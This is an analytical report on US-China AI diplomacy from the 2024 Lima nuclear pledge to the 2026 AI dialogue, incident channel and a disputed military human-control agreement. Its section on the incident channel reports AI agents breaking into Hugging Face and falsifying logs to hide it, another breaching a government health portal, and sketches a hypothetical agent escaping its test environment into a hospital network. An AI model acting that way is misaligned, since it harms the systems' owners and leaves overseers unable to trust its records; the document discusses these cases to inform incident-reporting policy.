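Sullivan wrote in his essay that the negotiation took "more than a year", but said on PBS that it took "nearly a year". Woodside and Lima were a year and a day apart, so the longer figure would mean that serious talks began before Woodside, which fits the newspaper story from that time about a planned ban. Sullivan is describing his own achievement and has some reason to stress how hard it was, but Dean's appeal and China's absence from the Seoul document are independent evidence that Beijing was slow to agree.

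### The part that needed Xi

Officials wrote the sentence. A reporter who asked Sullivan whether China's position had moved also remarked that Sullivan had obviously negotiated the agreement ahead of time. Sullivan did not dispute this, and the matching passages in the two governments' accounts would be hard to explain otherwise. Wang could also have made the statement himself, since as foreign minister he has the authority to speak for China. Dean had not asked for a summit when he called for a declaration in May.

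But Wang did not have the authority to decide this issue. China's nuclear forces take their orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so a rule about which human decides on nuclear war is largely a rule about Xi's own powers. Diplomats could draft it and negotiate its wording, but it is hard to imagine them publishing it without his consent. The date of Xi's approval is not public, and he may have given it weeks before he flew to Peru.

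China's English readout lists Wang and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff in the Party, as attending, neither of whom commands troops. The Chinese version adds "and others" (*deng*), so military officers may also have attended.

Lima is good but incomplete evidence that China commits itself only at summits. Beijing had not given the same assurance when lower-ranking US officials asked for it, but gave it when Xi met Biden. However, the wording had been cut down by then, and Sullivan and Wang had spent months working on it. It is clearer that Xi had to approve the pledge than that he had to meet Biden to do so. The meeting at least gave officials a deadline, because Biden would have no later summit with Xi at which to announce anything.

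### What the pledge covers

The pledge applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear missile by machine without human authorisation would clearly break it. Much of what armed forces might want AI to do comes before or after that decision.

Before a decision to use nuclear weapons, satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, and people or machines judge whether the signals are real. Planners then work out which weapons would survive an attack and which targets to strike. After the decision, communications systems carry the order and guidance systems steer the missiles to their targets. AI could do all of this work without making the decision itself. The Western formula would cover most of it, because warnings inform the decision and launch orders execute it, but the Lima sentence doesn't mention informing or executing the decision.

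Suppose a country connects its early-warning sensors to an AI system. The system classifies a group of signals as a missile attack, calculates which of the country's own missiles the attack would destroy, and recommends launching forty of them at a list of targets. The leader has six minutes to decide. An officer reads out the recommendation, and the leader approves it before anyone has time to examine the sensor data.

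A human has made the decision, so the country has satisfied the words of the pledge, but the leader may have had little control. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system makes a million assessments a year and wrongly reports an attack in one of them on average, which makes it 99.9999 per cent accurate. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and the system never misses one, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms will be false. When real attacks are very rare, even an excellent detector is usually wrong when it reports one, so a leader who cannot check the report is probably approving a launch in response to an error.

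This arrangement would be harder to defend under the Western formula, because humans would also have to be involved in producing the warning. It might be enough for an officer to compare the signals with those from a separate radar. But "involvement" is also vague, and a government could claim that the officer who reads out the recommendation is involved.

Authority given in advance is another difficult case. The Washington Times describes a Soviet system known as Dead Hand, reportedly still in use in Russia, that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. If a leader switches on such a system during a crisis and dies an hour later, a human has arguably controlled the decision by making it beforehand. The Lima sentence does not specify when the human has to decide, what information the decision requires, or whether the human must be able to stop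 the launch afterwards. The presidents published no definitions that would settle these questions.

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not cover conventional forces, although AI may threaten nuclear stability most through them. According to testimony to a congressional commission on China, summarised by The Washington Times, AI could process enough sensor data to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea. A country that can find its rival's nuclear weapons can try to destroy them with conventional ones. Chinese military writers have argued that AI could weaken China's nuclear forces, and SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds similar worries about deterrence and escalation among Chinese experts. The United States could use AI to search for Chinese launchers without breaking the pledge, as long as a person decided on any nuclear strike. The separate sentence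 about prudent development of military AI does cover conventional forces, but it does not rule out anything specific.

Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the pledge. The presidents did not agree to inspections or promise to describe their command systems to each other. Sullivan notes that outsiders can detect missiles and warheads by their signatures, but that counting algorithms is much harder, and working out everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Both militaries would also be especially reluctant to show a rival the software inside their nuclear command systems. Even an inspector with full access to the computers might not learn how a leader would behave with six minutes to decide.

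### How much the pledge was worth

When asked in Lima, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He cared more about proving that they could agree than about the subject of the pledge, and he thought officials could start from a simple principle and build on it.

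Several outside observers shared this view. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the agreement a big victory for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated Woodside, and thought Russian nuclear threats had made the issue more pressing. A paper from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American group that favours a restrained foreign policy, called human control "a modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control talks. It noted that older treaties mostly limited the number of weapons and dealt less with how countries operate them. It considered rules that keep a human in the loop essential but insufficient.

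Sceptics can reply that China gave up nothing. Before the Woodside summit, Joe Wang, a former State Department and NSC official, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that China says it would never use nuclear weapons first and keeps only the minimum needed for deterrence. A country that intends to launch only after being hit has less need for a machine that can decide in seconds. Beijing had also already advocated human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, according to SIPRI. The commitment to "maintain" human control also implies that such control already exists.

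The United States gave up nothing either, because it had already accepted a broader rule two years earlier. It had also gone further at home. Nover points to a national security memorandum on AI that the White House issued in October 2024, and its accompanying framework barred American agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. The Lima pledge did not require China to issue an equivalent order.

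If China gave up nothing by making the promise, though, its long delay is odd. Sullivan writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" on serious security matters, although on PBS he called the same agreement "relatively low hanging fruit". The two remarks are compatible if the difficulty was diplomatic. China had to differ from Russia on one point, accept an American proposal, and discuss a nuclear subject with Washington, which it had long avoided. None of this required the army to change its equipment or procedures.

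The claim that China merely described its existing practice is also uncertain, because it relies on what China says about its nuclear policy, and outsiders do not know how China would use AI in nuclear command. If its forces ever planned to launch on warning of an attack instead of after one, the leader would have the same few minutes to decide as in the example above, and the promise would constrain China. In 2024, the promise most likely restricted little militarily. Its value depended on whether officials later used it to start discussing warning systems and definitions, where the two countries would have had to make real choices.

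The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote *Biden and Xi's statement on AI and nuclear is just the tip* just after the meeting. It called the agreement a great achievement at face value but stressed that it was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. The group thought much would depend on Trump. It took some hope from the concern he had voiced about AI and nuclear weapons that May, but thought his foreign policy was too unpredictable to rely on.

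### The last two months under Biden

The presidents left no instructions for developing the pledge, whereas at Woodside they had told their teams to follow up. In their accounts of the Lima meeting, both governments praised their existing channels of communication, but neither named officials to work on nuclear weapons and AI or set a date for them to meet. Sullivan told reporters that he was not predicting further steps and that it was up to China whether to take any. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

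Unofficial discussion continued on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump took office, when American and Chinese specialists met online for the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025). Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, gave the welcoming remarks, and the panel included Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

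## Beijing and Washington, 2026: an intergovernmental dialogue and an incident channel

There is no public sign of official talks devoted to AI in the twenty months after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, though many people had expected him to revive them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, his government was fairly lukewarm about such talks, and its dealings with Beijing over AI centred on chip exports and computing power. The Geneva channel lapsed, as did the State Department's post of special envoy for critical and emerging technology, whose acting holder had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva.

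Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the Geneva talks being run by generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council. But McGuire, who worked on the talks, recalls that the American side included leading technical experts. A simpler explanation is that the channel was a Biden initiative with no second round scheduled, so it could end without Trump cancelling anything.

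Trump and Xi met for the first time in Trump's second term on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea. They approved a trade truce that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent had negotiated in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. In China's readout, Xi listed AI among the fields where the two countries could cooperate, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The American summary of the deal covered fentanyl, rare earths, soybeans and other issues, but announced no AI talks. Busan therefore reached only the first level of the five-level scale, a subject discussed, and only according to the Chinese account. The meeting mattered for AI mostly because it left the trade negotiators running the most active official channel between the two governments.

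### The May summit in Beijing

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, an AI model called Mythos had given both governments a new reason to talk. Anthropic, the American company that built it, had kept it from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. Relations over technology were otherwise poor. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, and that Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

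Bessent was the first to announce the talks, telling CNBC during the summit that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Trump sounded less sure. Asked about guardrails by Fox News, he said they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing, but then said he wanted some anyway.

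Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun formally announced on 19 May that the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Washington issued no statement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the US was less ready for the talks than China. Similarly, in August 2024, only Beijing's readout mentioned a second round after Geneva. This time, though, an American cabinet member had already confirmed the plan on television.

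Like the Woodside agreement, the May agreement was an agreement to talk. It gave officials a mandate from both presidents, but neither government disclosed an agenda. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told AFP, in a report carried by TAG24, that the topics might be broader than in 2024 and could include AI's effect on youth employment. He also thought that leaving chips for separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. His centre, Tsinghua CISS (2026), described the agreement as resuming the earlier governmental dialogue.

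Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They started after about four months, compared with six months between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks.

### New York, then Washington

The first session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the trade talks at some length but has only one sentence on AI. The Chinese accounts do not give the length of the AI discussion or name anyone who joined specifically for it.

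On 24 September a Commerce Ministry spokesman described it as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks were then in their eighth round. By specifying "under the mechanism", the ministry could call the dialogue the first without denying the earlier one in Geneva. Other Chinese commentators stress continuity. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the 2026 talks extended and deepened the channel agreed near San Francisco in 2023.

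The idea for an incident channel also came up before the presidents met. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). According to the Arabic news site Arab48, the risks he had in mind included cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting out of control.

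Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." A few hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and called for keeping AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In the talks, Li writes, Xi proposed continuing the AI dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse of AI.

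Xi's remark resembles the Lima pledge, in which both governments affirmed human control over one specific decision. But in Washington only Xi spoke of human control, and he applied it to AI development in general without saying what China would do to ensure it. His remark is much too vague to bind China by the standard of the French nuclear-test declarations, and without a matching American statement it does not reach the third level of the scale either.

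The summit produced an agreement on the dialogue and the channel, but officials had apparently settled both beforehand. In a statement of 28 September, China's Commerce Ministry counted the consensus on AI among the results of the trade round of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry also said the round was meant to deliver results for the leaders' meeting. Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent were also acting on what the presidents had agreed in May. The episode therefore shows that two officials at their level can work out an AI agreement between themselves, but not whether Beijing would have let He do so without the earlier summit and another due a day later.

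### One agreement in two texts

The White House published its account, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the passages on AI from both. Each passage has three sentences, which cover, in the same order, a dialogue on risks and benefits, the date of the next exchange, and a communication channel for incidents. Officials had clearly worked from a common draft, as they had in Lima.

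The two texts differ slightly on the date. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026", Beijing "in November 2026", and the Commerce Ministry before the end of that month. Any session in November would satisfy all three. The Chinese-language version of the list also omits "bilateral" before the incident channel, but this probably means nothing, since it says that the two sides agreed to set the channel up.

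The American and Chinese texts differ mainly over the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, so the American text refers to the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and "SI incidents", while China's refers to the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and "AI incidents". The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but China's eight points contain no such agreement.

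Trump made a weaker claim than his staff, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's Foreign Ministry then declined to confirm or deny this. According to Mint, it said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". But on 28 September Guo was still calling the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The next day, the White House announced, Trump signed an executive order to replace the old term in the United States.

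The dispute probably has little practical effect, because the White House uses its term for AI in general, so the two names cover the same technology. If the term had the meaning specialists usually give "superintelligence", a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, there might be nothing to report through the channel for years. The exchange is more useful for showing how Beijing treats an American president's claims about what Xi accepted. Beijing avoided embarrassing Trump but changed nothing in its own documents. Such claims warrant caution, as does Trump's remark that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, which Xi's speech contradicted within hours.

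The dialogue remains at the second level of the scale. The incident channel is harder to place because the two governments used matching words and promised to create something specific. But a channel is a means of talking, and neither text requires a government to report any incident through it or sets a date for it to open. A list of incidents that each country must report would move the agreement to the fourth level.

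China's text also distinguishes between what the two presidents did and what "the two sides" did. The heads of state endorse the results of the trade consultations and "give instructions that they be implemented", while on AI the two sides simply agree. Whether the presidents' instruction also covers AI would matter most if a ministry did not want to cooperate. The instruction does cover AI if AI belongs to the results of the trade round, as the Commerce Ministry says. If not, officials have only the general mandate of May and the September agreement itself.

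### What it means that the trade team holds the file

Diplomats and a White House official had led the Geneva talks, but Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led those in 2026. According to the Global Times report, the two governments agreed that He and Bessent, as heads of their trade teams, would establish the dialogue.

Asia Society, writing before the September session, attributes the American choice of Bessent to his long-standing interest in AI and to the president having put him in charge of the trade negotiations from which the dialogue grew. The Chinese choice may mirror this, since He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart. It need not mean that Beijing considers AI a trade issue.

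The arrangement has clear advantages over the Geneva talks. He Lifeng outranks every official China sent to Geneva, so he is better placed to make Chinese ministries cooperate. The trade teams also meet often, and an AI session attached to their talks takes place whenever they meet.

The weak point is expertise, because the US Treasury does not normally handle AI policy. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle with the many agencies that will want to take part. The government's main team for testing advanced models is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its specialists on nuclear and radiological risks from AI are at the Energy Department, and its specialists on cyberattacks are at the National Security Agency. CAISI has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after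 four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its test results.

China has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency, the police, the intelligence service and several ministries all have some claim to AI policy, but none is clearly in charge of judging what the most advanced models could do. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which decisions rest with people who do not understand the models rather than with those who do. A vice premier can convene the experts but cannot quickly create a Chinese equivalent of CAISI.

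The Foreign Ministry still has a role. Guo answers questions about the dialogue, and on 28 September he repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid supplement in the Los Angeles Times that presents the Chinese view, Wang Yi describes a division of work in which diplomatic channels coordinate, the militaries keep up their own regular dialogue, and the trade and finance departments strengthen their contacts. That gives the Foreign Ministry a general coordinating role, although He Lifeng leads the negotiations on AI.

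The armed forces are on a separate track. After the eight points, China's list includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it does not connect the memorandum with AI. The official who leads the AI dialogue has no authority over the People's Liberation Army, so the dialogue cannot settle how either military uses AI. Neither track would fully cover an incident that started in a civilian company and reached a military network.

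Chips pose the opposite problem, because the trade team may be too closely involved with them. The United States had ruled out negotiating on chip controls in Geneva. In September 2026 Xi was still pressing for looser controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests. Sun's advice to keep chips out of the AI talks became harder to follow with the same two men leading on trade and AI. They might be able to reach a bargain that the Geneva delegates could not, such as China accepting a reporting rule in return for chips. Such a deal would make it easy to confirm McGuire's suspicion that Beijing uses AI talks to obtain American technology, and an American president would probably have trouble defending the deal at home.

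The AI dialogue is also vulnerable to a breakdown in the trade talks. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it by two months. If the truce collapsed and He and Bessent stopped meeting, the AI dialogue would lose both its setting and its leaders, perhaps when the two countries most needed to talk about an incident.

### What the incident channel lacks

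Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". He notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Arab48 reported that the American fact sheet also does not name the agencies that would run it.

The two governments may have had in mind incidents like two recent ones involving AI agents. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Neither victim was in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on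 incidents that do serious damage to people, property or the economy. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on a Friday evening in California, which is Saturday morning in China. The agent escapes its test environment and gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, seeking only computing power. It copies itself from one machine to another for several hours, then overloads the servers that hold the patient records. The hospital cancels operations and diverts ambulances. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to a data centre in the United States.

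In Chengdu, an accident may look the same as an attack by American intelligence. If American officials tell Beijing within an hour that a company has lost control of an agent, and explain how to shut it out, China has less reason to retaliate and the hospital recovers sooner. But four things have to be in place before anyone can send that message.

First, the company has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, the company's lawyers may well advise it to investigate before admitting anything. American officials could then learn about the hospital from Chinese officials. Even an honest company may not know what happened if the agent has altered its logs, as the agents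 in the Hugging Face break-in tried to do.

The two governments also need a threshold for reporting incidents. Chan's criterion is serious harm, which would produce a message only after the servers had failed. Triolo suggests a lower one, unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would have required a message hours earlier, when the hospital could still have disconnected its network, but it would also produce far more messages. If, hypothetically, agents broke into foreign systems 200 times a year and did serious harm twice, 99 per cent of the reports would concern break-ins that did no serious harm. Each would still be an admission that one country's product had entered the other's computers. Governments would be tempted to interpret the rule narrowly, and the people reading the reports might stop taking them seriously.

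The channel also needs people to send and receive messages, and Triolo expects both governments to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The trade teams would be a poor substitute in an emergency. A Treasury official could call a contact at China's Commerce Ministry, but that ministry doesn't run hospitals or defend networks, so it would have to find the right people elsewhere in the government. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. The hospital incident would not normally need Xi's attention, although an official who feared blame might refer it to superiors and wait for an answer.

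Even when a line works, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing refused.

Deciding what to put in the message may be the hardest part. To help the hospital, the Americans would have to explain which software flaw the agent exploited and how it spread. Other hospitals, including American ones, may have the same flaw, and Chinese intelligence could use it. The logs might also show what an unreleased model can do. If the Americans leave all this out, they would be saying only that it was an accident, which a government would also say after a deliberate attack. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

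Reporting is even harder when a Chinese model causes an incident in the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If someone in a third country runs one as an agent and it breaks into a hospital's network in Ohio, the Chinese developer may have no logs and never learn of the incident. A duty to report would then accomplish little, and Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing. Deliberate attacks by criminals raise much the same difficulty. Sisson counts deliberate attacks using AI as a second category of incident, alongside accidents and unexpected behaviour during research.

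In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would fill several of these gaps. It would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some practical or strategic value in taking part.

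The review afterwards would help with credibility, because a false claim of accident is riskier if the Americans have to explain the Chengdu incident to Chinese specialists a month later, with evidence. Routine exchanges would also let the officials on each end of the line get to know each other beforehand. The proposal gives places in subgroups to technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, whom a trade delegation normally lacks. Companies would still need a domestic duty to report, which only their own governments can impose.

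### Near the limit, or a useful start

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to make concessions. He still sees some value in the dialogue, which could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them (VOA reports both views).

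Others put more weight on the second point. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about risk, including what each country could do within its own system to reduce it. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit, but valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating.

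Both judgements can be right, since a first measure can be useful and still be close to the limit of what is possible. It is less clear that relations between the two countries set that limit. Sharing software flaws or logs with a rival requires trust, and McGuire is probably right that little more is possible there. But the United States could require American companies to report serious incidents to the government without any cooperation from China. The main obstacle to such a rule in September was Trump's opposition to new rules on AI. He had told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, while his Treasury secretary was proposing a notification system that would work much better with a domestic reporting rule in place.

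Beijing can order Chinese companies to report an incident without much public argument, but it has less practice in promptly telling a rival government about an embarrassing failure. Lower-level officials may hesitate to do so without approval from above. A channel between technical staff would work only if Xi, or someone he trusts, had told the Chinese staff in advance what they could send without asking.

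## Shenzhen, November 2026: a spoken agreement on military decisions

On 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The most important claim about AI came a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This would be a much wider promise than Xi's pledge in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent is the only known source for it.

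### Bessent's version and Xi's

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways in one interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the Trump administration's term for AI). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

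These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision, including the route of a patrol drone. The second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the start of a major operation. If a general sent out a swarm of armed drones that chose their own targets for the next six hours, the general would satisfy the third rule but break the first.

The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua. The account does not mention military use. It presents the statement as Xi's proposal and reports no reply from Trump, although it does report Trump's statement that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

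Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated them on 23 October to two American visitors, the investor John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, according to Xinhua's Russian service. The wording in the Shenzhen readout is therefore weak evidence of a new agreement.

Trump's known remarks are even vaguer. At the APEC summit, VOA quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and saying "we have to watch it. We have to be careful". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks to Xi in Shenzhen dealt with trade, American farmers, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran.

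### Whether Xi agreed to it

In the week after the summit, VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. No later text or Chinese confirmation was known by early December.

Beijing may simply have left the agreement out. China's main readout from Lima also omitted part of what Xi had affirmed, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson supplied it a day later. No similar statement is known to have followed the Shenzhen meeting.

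Alternatively, Xi may have repeated his general formula, and the Americans may have understood it to cover the armed forces. They could easily have made that inference. Ten days before the interview, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which is close to Xi's wording and does not mention the military. He also had a reason to present what he had heard as favorably as possible, since the presidents announced no trade deal in Shenzhen and he gave no specifics about their trade discussion. In September the White House had also claimed that Xi accepted the term "super intelligence", but Beijing never confirmed it.

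The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence is thin. Beijing is not known to have contradicted Bessent, and he was describing a meeting he had just returned from.

Neither the subject nor the setting ruled out a written text. On 25 November Wang Yi and the Dutch foreign minister issued a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. The statement shows that China will endorse a written text on military AI, though it did not restrict any weapon. Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement in November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

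On the published record, the military agreement is at the first level of the five-level scale (a subject discussed), and only the American side says it was discussed. It would reach the third level (a principle stated by both sides) if Beijing publicly repeated any of Bessent's three versions. The broader idea of human control over AI is closer to the third level, because Xi and an American cabinet member have now both endorsed it publicly. But their wording differs, and Bessent mentioned it as a topic for an exchange of practices.

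The agreement is also very unlikely to bind China legally, because an American official's description of what Xi said in private is not a public Chinese declaration.

The Lima pledge was much narrower but had a far better record.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major military actions" |
| Role of humans | "Control" | "Involved" |
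| American source | White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese source | Two Foreign Ministry accounts | None known for the military rule |

Humans also have a weaker role than under the Lima rule, at least in Bessent's wording, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The Shenzhen rule would be a step back if it replaced the Lima one for nuclear weapons, but nobody has suggested that it does, and the two can apply side by side.

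### "Major military action" and "involved"

Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

"Major" could refer to the size of an action or to its consequences. Suppose an uncrewed Chinese boat fires one burst at a Philippine coastguard vessel and kills three sailors. The action is small, but it could draw in the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines. If "major" means large, the boat may fire without human approval. If it means likely to escalate, somebody has to judge the likely reaction before the boat fires, which is hard even for a human.

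Defensive weapons raise the opposite problem. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. Bessent's first version, which covers any military decision that AI makes, might prohibit a more advanced system of this kind. His other two versions would probably allow it, unless a government considered defending a fleet a major action.

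The meaning of "involved" matters even more. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. It also distinguishes recognising a target, which armies already use AI to do, from deciding to destroy it.

In a hypothetical attack by 200 drones on air-defence radars, the commander might approve the operation once and let the software pick the targets. At an assumed accuracy of 98 per cent, about four drones would hit something else, perhaps a civilian radio mast. If one officer had to confirm every target and the drones arrived within ten minutes, the officer would have three seconds for each, enough to press a button but hardly enough to notice a mistake. Checking each target properly would require more officers, fewer drones or a slower attack,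 all of which would reduce the military advantage of using AI.

China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA. It would therefore have to give up some of that speed under a strict rule, but very little under a loose one. Liao worries that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. He adds that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants them to develop these before a disaster happens.

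China defines autonomous weapons narrowly, excluding any with an off switch, which would make it easy to read the agreement loosely. An operator who holds the switch might count as "involved" in everything the weapon does, including strikes the operator never sees.

Bessent is also poorly placed to settle these questions, since the Treasury has no authority over American forces. The two militaries hold their own talks. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen. The Korea Times says the Shanghai talks were about unsafe encounters and does not mention AI. It also cites a report that the militaries were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, and that differing views within the American government had slowed progress. If officers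 need months to agree on how ships and aircraft should avoid each other, defining human involvement in AI decisions will probably take longer.

### The planned agenda and the session due on 27 November

Bessent had set out his plans for the AI dialogue on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He described Shenzhen as a chance to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). First, he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him. The second item was human judgement, and the third was the incident channel, which the governments were still establishing.

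The item on testing was more specific than anything in the September texts, which referred only to exchanging views on risks and benefits. It would also be useful even if the two sides had little trust in each other. For example, they could compare how they check whether a model helps an amateur break into a computer network, without revealing how any particular model performed. Comparing results would be harder, because the results would show each side what the other's models can do.

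The plan did not include slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Bessent warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

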